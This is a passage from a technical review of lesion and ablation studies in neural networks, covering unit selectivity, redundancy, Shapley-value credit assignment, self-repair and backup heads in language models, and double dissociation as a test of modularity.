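|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 10, 12, 14 |
| Second layer | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1, 3, 5 |

Within each layer, more selective units always matter more, so the rank correlation is 1. Over all six units, the correlation is −0.54, because the second layer's units are more selective but the first layer is more vulnerable to ablation.

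One exception to the within-layer result is the second layer of the garment networks, where removing the least selective units did more damage than removing units at random. Amjad and colleagues describe a case that could explain this, in which the most selective units all pick out the same easy class. A network that keeps only those units would fail on the other classes.

In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, about 70 of the 250 units were active. The networks could not classify anything without those 70, but worked as before when the other 180 were removed. This is one of the clearest results, but it shows only that the measures can tell working units from dead ones, which is much easier than ranking the working units. In networks with sigmoid units or batch normalisation, the measures had little or no clear relationship with damage.

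Amjad and colleagues argue that Simpson's paradox reconciles their findings with those of Morcos and colleagues. The paradox probably accounts for part of the difference, but Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer of their CIFAR-10 network and still found a negative relationship in the early layers, which mixing layers cannot explain. The training method may be a better explanation, because the convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation, for which Amjad and colleagues got no clear results either.

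### What a network relies on and what it needed to learn

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, object to the whole ablation approach. Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned its other weights with that unit present. It can show that the trained network relies on the unit, but not that the network had to learn a selective unit or that having one was an advantage.

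The private toy network depends on a class-selective unit, but the shared toy network shows that the task can be solved without one. In the private network, unit 1 is active only for class A, so its selectivity is 1, and removing it destroys recognition of A. The shared network distinguishes the same two classes with a single unit whose activity is 2 for A and 1 for B, which gives it a selectivity of only a third.

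To test what networks need to learn, Leavitt and Morcos changed the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\overline{S}$$

where $\overline{S}$ is the mean selectivity of the units, averaged first within each convolutional layer and then over layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. The output layer is exempt, since it has to be selective to name a class. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

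| Network and images | Mean selectivity reduced by a factor of | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 (from 0.35 to 0.22) | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 (from 0.35 to 0.12) | none detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | about −1 point |

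Rewarding class selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting tested. In ResNet18, the strongest setting reduced accuracy to about 25%, from 51.6% without any reward or penalty.

The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the mixture with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not all simply moved into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same at every penalty strength, so these layers kept highly selective mixtures even when their single units became less selective.

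They conclude that selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. The experiments support this for the image classifiers they trained. Selective units may still matter in an ordinary network, and the ski resort experiment shows that removing a few units can ruin accuracy on a class. The penalised networks reached a different solution, so they provide little evidence about how an unpenalised network works.

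Leavitt and Morcos (2020) propose a more direct test of selective units in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. If a network needs units that are selective for a feature such as curves, removing them should reduce accuracy on images with that feature, and the reduction should grow with the units' selectivity. If the network relies more on selective mixtures of units, removing those mixtures should reduce accuracy more than removing single units. The correlation that Zhou and colleagues found between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy on any one class is roughly what the first prediction requires, with classes in place of features, but it doesn't test the second.

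### Selective units in early training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) examined why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. They followed ResNet-50 networks through 90 epochs (passes through all the training images) of training on ImageNet. These networks have an initial convolution followed by four successive groups of layers.

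Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first epoch. In the first three groups, it fell over the next few epochs and then levelled off, while in the last group it stayed high.

Ranadive and colleagues then removed units at different stages of training, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the first and third groups, removing selective units did more damage in early epochs than later, while the effect of random removal stayed about the same. This pattern was less clear in the second group. Even in the early epochs, random removal did more damage than removing selective units in all three of these groups. Removing selective units did more damage than random removal only in the last group.

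This agrees with the negative relationship that Morcos and colleagues found in early layers. Ranadive and colleagues ranked the units of several layers together, so Simpson's paradox could explain their results too. It probably doesn't explain the results for the first group, where selectivity falls with depth. If earlier layers are also more vulnerable in that group, ranking the layers together should have made selective units look more important than they are.

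They also applied the selectivity penalty to the first three groups, starting at different times. A strong penalty from the start of training lowered accuracy throughout. The same penalty had almost no effect if it began after the first or fifth epoch. Networks whose penalty stopped after a few epochs took more than 20 further epochs to recover. Rewarding selectivity early did not help.

The proposed explanation is that a network is nearly linear at the start of training, so its later layers can make crude use of class-selective activity from early layers. The activity patterns of the first group and the last layers were much more similar in the first few epochs than later, which supports this explanation. The selective units that remain in early layers would then be left over from this initial use, which mostly stops as training continues.

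The evidence that early selectivity matters is good, but the mechanism is still a guess, as Ranadive and colleagues acknowledge. A weak penalty on selectivity from the start of training made little difference, and a strong one might disrupt the first epoch for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Applying an equally strong penalty to some other property of the units would help rule this out.

### Newer vision models

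Most current vision models are transformers, and studies suggest that some of their units also matter more for particular classes. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces the most influential units from layer to layer for each image. At most layers, certain units appear in these paths far more often for images of one class than for images of others. *ReMem* (2025) finds that the units near the output whose removal most changes the model's answers are highly predictive of the class, though it illustrates this with ten selected units.

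Ablating larger groups of units gives clearer results. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) identifies connected units that respond to the concepts in an image. In its tests on transformers, removing these units lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random units. The difference doesn't show how many of the units serve only one class.

The number of units that must be lost before a model fails to recognise an object can vary widely between parts of the same system. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) examines InstructBLIP, which answers questions about images. Recognition fails after the loss of 8 to 26% of the units in the part that first processes the image, but after the loss of only 0.33 to 1.63% in the Q-Former, a smaller part that passes visual information to the language model. For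 dogs, the thresholds are 20,000 of 239,616 units in the first part and 70 of 9,216 in the Q-Former. A small, critical set of units may therefore reflect a bottleneck in the design more than a specialised module for dogs.

Damage to one class can also improve recognition of others, as Zhou and colleagues had already noticed. In the audio model of *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, removing class-specific units improved recognition of country and pop music. As with the gain on fives in the small digit classifier, this is probably because the model now assigns some borderline cases to another class.

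In newer work, too, selective units are not always causally important. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studies units that respond to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise. Their activity follows the distribution of brightness values in the noise, but restoring that activity does not improve the model's reconstruction of the image. This result extends the doubts of Morcos and colleagues to units selective for a feature rather than a class, a case they had left open.

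Size may make single-unit results harder to generalise. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for units that behave similarly in independently trained models, including vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. The number of such shared units grows roughly as

$$R\propto N^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

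where $N$ is the total number of units. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60%. The shared units become more selective as models grow, while the rest remain less selective. Experiments that remove random units from a large model will therefore hit fewer and fewer of the selective ones, and experiments that pick out selective units will describe a shrinking part of the model.

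## Redundant units, interacting units and recovery

If removing one unit hardly changes a network's accuracy, the unit may be idle, or the remaining units may be able to compensate for its loss. Accuracy after removing one unit can't distinguish these cases, so researchers also remove units in pairs and larger groups, or measure how the rest of the network responds to the damage.

### Two units

Suppose only two units matter for recognizing a class. Let $v(12)$ be the share of its images that the network recognizes with both units working, $v(1)$ the share with only unit 1 working, and so on. In one network either unit suffices, and in another both are needed.

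| | $v(12)$ | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(\text{none})$ | Cost of losing one unit | Cost of losing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both units are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the performance drops from single-unit lesions gives the wrong total in both networks. When either unit suffices, removing just one has no effect, so the drops sum to 0, even though removing both lowers performance by 1. The sum is 2 in the network that needs both units, because each lesion alone lowers performance by 1, although performance can fall by only 1 in total.

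The Shapley value, a unit's average contribution when units join the network in random order, gets the total right. Where either unit suffices, a unit adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second. Where both are needed, it adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second. Each unit's Shapley value is therefore 1/2 in both networks, so it does not distinguish them. The interaction term does:

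$$I = v(12)-v(1)-v(2)+v(\text{none})$$

The interaction term is −1 where either unit suffices and +1 where both are needed. A negative value means ablating both units together reduces performance by more than the sum of the reductions from ablating each one alone.

With more units, removing them in pairs can also mislead. Suppose a network recognizes a class if units 1 and 2 both work, or if units 3 and 4 both work. Removing any single unit does no harm. Of the six possible pairs, removing 1 and 2 or removing 3 and 4 is also harmless, but removing any of the other four stops the network from recognizing the class. Each unit is an insufficient but necessary part of a set that is unnecessary but sufficient, which philosophers call an INUS condition. Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019), in *Lost in translation*, argue that this is the normal situation in large networks, including brains, and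 that many parts must therefore be modeled jointly. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since a layer of just 20 units has about a million subsets.

Nachev and colleagues also expect damage to a large network to grow roughly with the number of silenced nodes, with no clear ranking among the nodes. This expectation fits random damage better than targeted damage. In the ski resort experiment, silencing 20 well-chosen units harmed performance on the class far more than silencing the other 492.

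A negative interaction doesn't prove that two units carry the same information. Suppose the score for "seven" leads its nearest rival by 3 points. A unit that detects the top bar adds 2 points to this lead, a unit that detects the slanting stroke adds another 2, and everything else subtracts 1. Removing either unit alone leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still correct, but removing both leaves a lead of −1 and the answer is wrong. The interaction measured on accuracy is −1, as it would be for two copies of one unit, even though these units detect different features. The interaction measured on the lead is $3-1-1+(-1)=0$. Researchers who want to know whether two units duplicate each other should therefore look at the scores as well as at accuracy.

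### Removing more and more units

A cumulative ablation curve plots accuracy against the share of units removed. If a researcher removes a share $f$ of a large layer at random, at least one of three identical units survives with probability $1-f^3$. A single essential unit survives with probability $1-f$, and three essential units all survive with probability $(1-f)^3$.

| Share of units removed | Any of three copies suffices | One essential unit | Three essential units |
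|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 90% | 73% |
| 30% | 97% | 70% | 34% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 70% | 66% | 30% | 3% |

Copies produce a curve that starts flat and falls late, while units that depend on one another produce one that falls at once.

Morcos and colleagues used such curves to compare networks that had learned general patterns with ones that had memorised their training data. They forced memorisation by shuffling some or all of the training labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". Since no network can predict random labels for new images, they measured accuracy on the training images. On digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on correct labels, although the curves did not always follow the exact share of shuffled labels. The proposed explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's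 capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter.

The difference also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the rank correlation between the area under the ablation curve and test accuracy was 0.914. So the curves give information about how well a network has learned, but little about which units work together.

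Morcos and colleagues used dropout to train networks to classify digits with correct or shuffled labels, randomly zeroing 10%, 20% or 30% of the units. All the networks kept nearly all their training accuracy until the share of units ablated reached the share zeroed in training. Beyond that share, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on correct labels, which were about equally robust at all three dropout rates.

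Their explanation is that a memorising network can guard against dropout by copying information to other units, but training encourages only as many copies as the dropout level used in training requires. In the table, three copies rarely all fail at 30%, but they do so a third of the time at 70%. The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the curves don't show whether the network contains any copies. A network could also withstand damage up to some level if many different features together gave the correct class a larger lead.

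### Pairs in a small digit classifier

Meyes and colleagues looked for redundancy more directly in 2019. Their digit classifier had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and ten outputs. They silenced the 20 units of the first hidden layer one at a time, then in pairs.

Removing a single unit lowered accuracy by up to 44.5 percentage points, but removing unit 6, 11, 13 or 18 alone had little effect. These four units were probably idle rather than redundant, because the distribution of their incoming weights had not changed significantly from its random starting state. Meyes and colleagues then trained 20 more networks and found that, across all 400 first-layer units, removing a unit usually reduced accuracy more if its weights had changed more in training. The weights help distinguish idle units from redundant ones, because removing a unit with a perfect backup would also have little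 effect.

Ablating some pairs of units reduced accuracy by more than the two single ablations combined. Units 4 and 16 showed the largest excess. With both 12 and 19 ablated, the network misclassified more than half of all sixes that it had still recognized after losing either one. For units 5 and 10, the images that the network misclassified only after the double ablation were ones and threes that lie close together on a t-SNE map of the raw images. Joint gains in accuracy could also exceed the sum of the single gains. Ablating unit 5 raised accuracy on fives by 3.14 points and ablating unit 10 raised it by 0.45, but ablating both raised it by 5.16.

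Meyes and colleagues conclude that different units represent some features redundantly. They may be right, but each lesion could instead remove different evidence for a six, and the correct class could lead by enough that the answer changes only when both kinds of evidence are gone. Their three examples come from 190 possible pairs, so they don't show how common the effect is.

Kousar and Zia removed pairs of blocks from the smallest MambaVision model, an image classifier with six attention blocks and six Mamba blocks. Nine of the 66 pairs had a significant interaction. All nine interactions were negative and between blocks of the same type. Seven were between adjacent blocks, but two pairs of adjacent blocks of different types showed no interaction.

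They then repeated their control with shuffled changes of the same size on the four strongest pairs, this time shuffling the changes to both blocks in the same way so that the two still pointed in similar directions. The real double lesions did 1.44 to 2.26 times as much damage as the two single lesions combined. For the shuffled changes the ratio was 1.33 to 1.69, and only one real pair compounded significantly more than its control. Any two disturbances of that size and alignment would therefore have produced most of the compounding in these pairs. The digit classifier's results don't show whether the same is true of units 4 and 16.

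Removing whole groups gave clearer results. In the smallest model, removing all six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Across three model sizes and both block types, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 for the aligned controls. The lost content mattered at the group level, and single lesions had greatly understated the blocks' combined effect.

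### Uneven layers in VGG-19

Meyes and colleagues also ablated groups of similar filters in VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional and three fully connected layers. For each filter, they silenced the 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of filters in the same layer whose weights were most similar to it. These groups are useful for studying redundancy because a filter's closest substitutes are likely to be in the same group.

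Silencing 10% of a layer did by far the most damage in layers 33 and 46, which are the 11th and 15th convolutional layers in the standard version of the network. The software's layer numbers also count normalisation, ReLU and pooling steps. When 25% was silenced, these two layers stood out less because damage had grown sharply in some earlier layers. Damage had hardly grown in layer 40, the 13th convolutional layer.

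Meyes and colleagues suggest that other layers, or other filters in the same layer, may duplicate what the ablated filters of layer 40 represent. Other layers seem unlikely to compensate, because each layer in VGG-19 feeds only the next. Any class information that survives the ablation must therefore pass through the remaining filters of layer 40.

The same percentage is also a different number of units in layers of different sizes. The first two convolutional layers of VGG-19 have 64 filters each and the last eight have 512 each, so silencing 25% removes 16 filters from an early layer and 128 from a late one. In the later digit network of Meyes and colleagues, half a layer was 32 feature maps in a convolutional layer and 256 neurons in a fully connected one.

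Removing the same number of filters from every layer would not always be fairer than removing the same fraction. If each layer had one essential filter, removing a random 25% of filters would remove it 25% of the time in any layer, whereas removing 16 filters would remove it 25% of the time in a layer of 64 and 3% of the time in a layer of 512. If every silenced filter instead adds a similar disturbance to the next layer, the number removed matters more. Comparisons between layers of different sizes therefore need both the number and the fraction removed. Layers 33, 40 and 46 all have 512 filters, so layer size cannot explain the differences among them.

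### Recovery after retraining

Damaged networks can recover quickly when retrained. Meyes and colleagues silenced 25% of the filters in layer 33 or 46 and retrained the network on ImageNet. They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores. The initial drop in accuracy varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which group of filters they silenced, but after one epoch of retraining the networks were within 1 point of their original accuracy.

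They then repeatedly silenced a random 25% of the same layer's filters, retraining after each round. Because a new draw could include filters that were already silent, the damage grew gradually. With about 80% of the filters silenced, the network still recovered to within 4 points.

During retraining they froze all layers "above" the damaged one. Elsewhere they use "upper" for the layers nearest the image, so the frozen layers were probably those before the damage, and the damaged layer and all later ones could still learn. This matters for interpreting the recovery, because the trainable layers could build new features from the frozen layers' unchanged output.

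Recovery after retraining shows that the remaining network can learn the task again, but not that the surviving units already held the lost information. In the private toy network, only unit 1 responds to class A, and units 3 and 4 are idle. Without unit 1, the layer has no information that identifies A. Retraining can give unit 3 the incoming weights that unit 1 had, and recognition of A returns in full, even though the network had no redundancy when the damage occurred.

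In VGG-19, at least three processes could have contributed to the recovery. The surviving filters may have carried enough information for later layers to use after some adjustment, as with the mismatched readout. Retraining on 1.2 million labelled photographs may have taught those filters something new. Some of the silenced filters may also have started working again if they were not held at zero during retraining, and Meyes and colleagues do not mention holding them there.

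Quick adjustment is especially plausible because the network uses batch normalisation. Retraining normally updates the stored means and standard deviations, and in pruned networks that alone can restore much of the lost accuracy. To separate the explanations, one could first update only these statistics, then retrain only the layers after the damage, and finally let the damaged layer learn too. If accuracy returned only in the last step, the recovery would probably depend on newly learned features.

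Slow recovery would be equally hard to interpret, because it could mean that the lost filters held something the others lacked, or just that the training settings were poor.

### A second lesion that undoes the first

Sometimes a second lesion reverses the damage from the first. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a clear case in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. They evolved the network by repeatedly mutating and recombining networks and keeping the best players. It scored 337 on average, better than random actions (148) but well below a human player (1,652).

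They first silenced each neuron and cut each connection, one at a time, running 512 trials per lesion and averaging 16 games in each trial. The 19 neurons alone allow 524,288 combinations of lesions, too many to test in full. They therefore estimated Shapley values by sampling 1,000 random orders of the neurons and of the connections, which gave about 70,000 different combinations.

Silencing neuron 0, which removes all 11 of its connections, had almost no effect. But cutting only its connection back to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection in the network.

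Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". An input neuron, number −4, excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes so active that it overrides the other actions, and the player freezes. Also cutting the connection from −4 removes the excitation, and the score recovers.

In simplified form, let $L$ be the loop and $P$ the connection from −4. The player works with both, with only $L$, or with neither, but fails with only $P$. The interaction term is $1-1-0+1=+1$, the same as for two units that are both needed. The Shapley values distinguish these cases, although they are not enough by themselves either. Here $L$ has 1/2, and $P$ has −1/2 because adding it alone makes the player fail, while adding it to $L$ changes nothing.

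The estimates for the real network agree. The loop and the connection from −4 had the strongest positive interaction of any pair of connections. Cutting only the connection from −4 changed little, but its Shapley value was large and negative. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of all neurons.

Single-lesion and Shapley rankings measure different things, although Fakhar and Hilgetag regard the single-lesion ranking as biased and the Shapley ranking as more accurate. A Shapley value averages a unit's effect over many networks that have lost most of their other parts, which is a reasonable way to divide credit for the score. The single lesion is the better test of what happens if neuron 0 fails in the intact network, and it correctly shows that almost nothing does.

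Agreement with another measurement doesn't settle which ranking is better, either. Lesions that lowered the score more also changed the correlations among the neurons' activities more, whereas the Shapley values showed no such relationship. This seems to support the single-lesion ranking, but both measures that agreed came from single lesions, so neither could capture the effects of lesioning neurons in combination.

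### Later layers that compensate at once

Later layers can offset the damage from an ablation immediately, without any change to the weights. Researchers have studied this mostly in transformers, where each layer adds its output to a running total and the final total determines a score, or logit, for every possible next word. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to a word's logit with everything else held fixed. Its total effect also includes how later layers respond. If the total effect of an ablation is smaller than the direct effect, later layers have offset part of the loss.

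*The Hydra Effect* measures recovery after ablation in a language model with 7 billion parameters that completed 1,209 factual statements. Ablating one attention layer, which moves information between words, often made a later attention layer contribute more. In one example, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. Late fully connected layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so no units had been randomly removed during training.

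No repair process is necessary for this. Let $x$ be the evidence for a class, let unit 1 have activity $a_1=x$, and let a later unit have activity

$$a_2=\max(0,\;x-a_1)$$

With $x=1$, unit 1 is at 1 and unit 2 is at 0. Silencing unit 1 raises unit 2 to 1, so the sum passed to the output is still 1. Unit 2 computes the same formula before and after the ablation. This compensation works only if $x$ can reach unit 2 without passing through unit 1. In a transformer, the running total provides such a route, and in a plain classifier, other units in unit 1's layer can provide it.

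Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested smaller components, single attention heads, on ordinary text in several families of models. They measured

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so that removing a useful head improved the prediction.

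Part of the effect was a by-product of normalisation. Before computing the logits, these models divide the running total by a number $S$ that reflects its overall size. Ablation usually makes the total smaller, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller too, which amplifies everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough. The replacement value also affects the rescaling. For one head they examined closely, the divisor shrank on every word tested after replacement with zero, and on 91% of them after resampling.

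### Backups and counterweights

Apparent recovery can also occur without a redundant component. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a component $P$ adds $x$ to a logit and a later component $N$ responds to $P$ by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. Ablating $P$ also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The loss of this opposing effect makes it look as though something had replaced most of $P$'s contribution.

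With $x=1$, $v(PN)=0.3$, $v(P)=1$, and $v(N)=v(\varnothing)=0$. The interaction is $-0.7$, which has the same sign as the interaction for a backup. But the counterweight $N$ has a Shapley value of $-0.35$, while each of two interchangeable units has $+0.5$. In the models studied, a few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation, and many of them behaved like $N$. The neurons responsible varied with the text.

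Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that counterweights are the general explanation. They asked four language models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the right answer. Instead of simply removing these neurons' signal, they set it to several levels $\lambda$, from its normal value ($\lambda=1$) through the midpoint between the two statements ($\lambda=0$) to its value for the opposite statement ($\lambda=-1$). They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons or directions contributed to the answer. A backup that switches on when the core fails should stay flat and then jump. A counterweight should change steadily:

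$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81, and was negative for 52 of those 68. Lines fitted at three levels also predicted the contributions at two levels in between fairly well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked, much less than in the experiments on attention heads.

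This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but weaker evidence for a general law, because the test used one kind of task and components chosen for their links to words such as "true" and "false". Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves could also fit the intermediate levels.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe compensation as coming from dormant backups. They studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads normally supply the name. Removing all three changed the lead of "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

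They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if one measures only its activity, its single-lesion effect and the output's sensitivity to small changes in it. Their method therefore removes a chosen set of components, then measures how much more damage each further lesion does than it did in the intact model. For a set of one, this increase in damage is the interaction term with its sign reversed. For a larger set, the change in a component's effect on the logits combines all its interactions with members of the set, including those among three or more components, so there is no need to test each combination separately.

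The method ranked a randomly chosen known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed three other heads, matched for depth and for the damage their removal caused, the figure fell to about 40%, so general damage doesn't explain the result. They also removed the three main heads while holding the heads their method had picked at their normal outputs. The lead of "Mary" then dropped sharply, which confirms that these heads' response had been sustaining it. The main limitation is that a researcher has to know beforehand which components to remove.

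The two accounts can be hard to tell apart, because a counterweight can look like a dormant backup. A counterweight that contributes 0.5 on its own and has a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing at $\lambda=1$, 0.5 at $\lambda=0$ and 1 at $\lambda=-1$. It looks dormant in the intact network and seems to switch on after an ablation, although its response is linear throughout. On GPT-2 small's naming task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly, all with negative slopes. A single ablation measures only one point on that line, so distinguishing a switch from a gradual response requires damaging the same component to several degrees.

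## Selective damage to groups of units as a test of modularity

To look for modules, researchers silence groups of units they suspect work together and compare the damage across tasks. They silence groups because silencing one unit at a time can miss a module whose units compensate for one another, and silencing random halves of a layer damages every module at once. They look above all for a double dissociation, in which each of two lesions impairs a task that the other spares.

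### Two lesions and two tasks

Suppose a researcher silences group 1, restores it, and then silences group 2. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 silenced | 30 | 2 |
| Group 2 silenced | 3 | 25 |

Finding that silencing a group of units abolishes task A but spares task B would be weak evidence for a module on its own, because B may be easier. Suppose both tasks use the same 100 interchangeable units, and A needs at least 90 of them while B needs only 50. Silencing any 20 units then abolishes A and spares B, even though no unit is specialized for either task.

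The second row rules this explanation out. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the numbers of units in the pool that survive lesions 1 and 2, and suppose that having more units never lowers accuracy on either task. Accuracy on task A is lower after lesion 1 than after lesion 2, so $r_1<r_2$. Accuracy on task B is lower after lesion 2 than after lesion 1, so $r_2<r_1$. These inequalities contradict each other, so the tasks don't depend on one common pool, however much they differ in difficulty.

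The proof depends on comparing the two lesions' effects on the same task. If lesion 1 lowered performance by 40 points on A and 10 on B, and lesion 2 lowered it by 20 and 5, a single pool and a milder second lesion would explain the results. If lesion 2 lowered it by 20 and 15 instead, a single pool could no longer explain the results, even though both lesions still impair A more than B. But each lesion impairs both tasks, so the groups contribute differently to the tasks without being independent modules.

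The same logic applies to parts of a network other than groups of units. Saha and colleagues, for example, calculate a double dissociation index for subspaces.

### Choosing the groups

Even a small layer has far too many subsets to test them all, so researchers need a rule for choosing groups. They have mainly used four:

| Rule | What goes into a group |
|---|---|
| Response | units that respond more to one kind of input than to others |
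| Causal effect | units whose loss, measured or estimated, does most harm to one task |
| Wiring | units with strong connections to one another |
| Learned mask | weights that a training procedure keeps because one task needs them |

If a researcher chooses units by their causal effect on task A, the informative results are the damage to task B and the damage to task A on images, or to related tasks, that were not used to choose the units.

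Different rules for grouping units can also produce different groups in the same network. For example, a network might classify a picture of a garment by both its type and the season for wearing it.

| Unit | Responds to | Helps to name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | long sleeves | the type |
| 2 | long sleeves | the season |
| 3 | thick fabric | the type |
| 4 | thick fabric | the season |

The same network can look distributed or modular depending on how its units are grouped. Units 1 and 2 belong together when grouped by response, and silencing them removes the evidence from sleeves for both tasks, which makes the network look distributed. It looks modular when units are grouped by effect, because silencing units 1 and 3 together ruins the naming of types without affecting the naming of seasons.

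Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found a disagreement of this kind in trained networks. They trained 270 fully connected digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Within each layer, they measured the similarity of every pair of units with four measures, each in a plain and a normalised version. Two of the four look at how units respond to inputs. One of these is the size of the covariance between the activities $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two units over $K$ test images:

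$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\right|$$

The other two measures look at how units affect the output. One of them uses the second derivative of the network's loss $L$:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

It is large if the effect of changing one unit depends on the activity of the other, so it corresponds to the interaction term for pairs of lesions, but for very small changes.

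Lange and colleagues then divided each layer into clusters by maximising the modularity score $Q$, using similarities in place of connections. The two input-based measures produced mostly the same clusters, as did the two output-based measures, but the input-based clusters agreed little with the output-based ones. This mismatch also existed in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

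Dropout raised $Q$ more than either of two penalties on large weights did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower $Q$ by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another. A high $Q$ can therefore indicate redundancy without any division of labour, and they point out that such redundancy has little to do with what people usually mean by a module.

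These networks are small, and digit recognition may not have a modular solution. Lange and colleagues also didn't silence their clusters, so they didn't measure which kind better predicts damage. But their result makes it risky to treat units that respond alike as a functional module before lesioning them to find out what they do.

### Faces, scenes and dogs

Vision researchers have looked for double dissociations in networks partly because human brains show them. The brain has regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and damage to such regions can cause selective deficits.

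In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) investigated why such a division might arise. Networks trained to recognize objects did poorly on faces, and networks trained on faces did poorly on objects, so the two tasks seem to need different features. Networks trained on both tasks developed separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in their design favoured this. Other visual categories also separated to varying degrees.

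Specialised groups of units can form without category labels in training. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, studied an AlexNet trained on unlabelled photographs. The network was trained to produce similar activity for altered versions of the same photograph while keeping its output dimensions as independent as possible.

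Prince and colleagues showed this network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and used a statistical test to find the units in each layer that responded more strongly to one category. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. The trained units' selectivity carried over to a new set of pictures, but the untrained units' selectivity did not.

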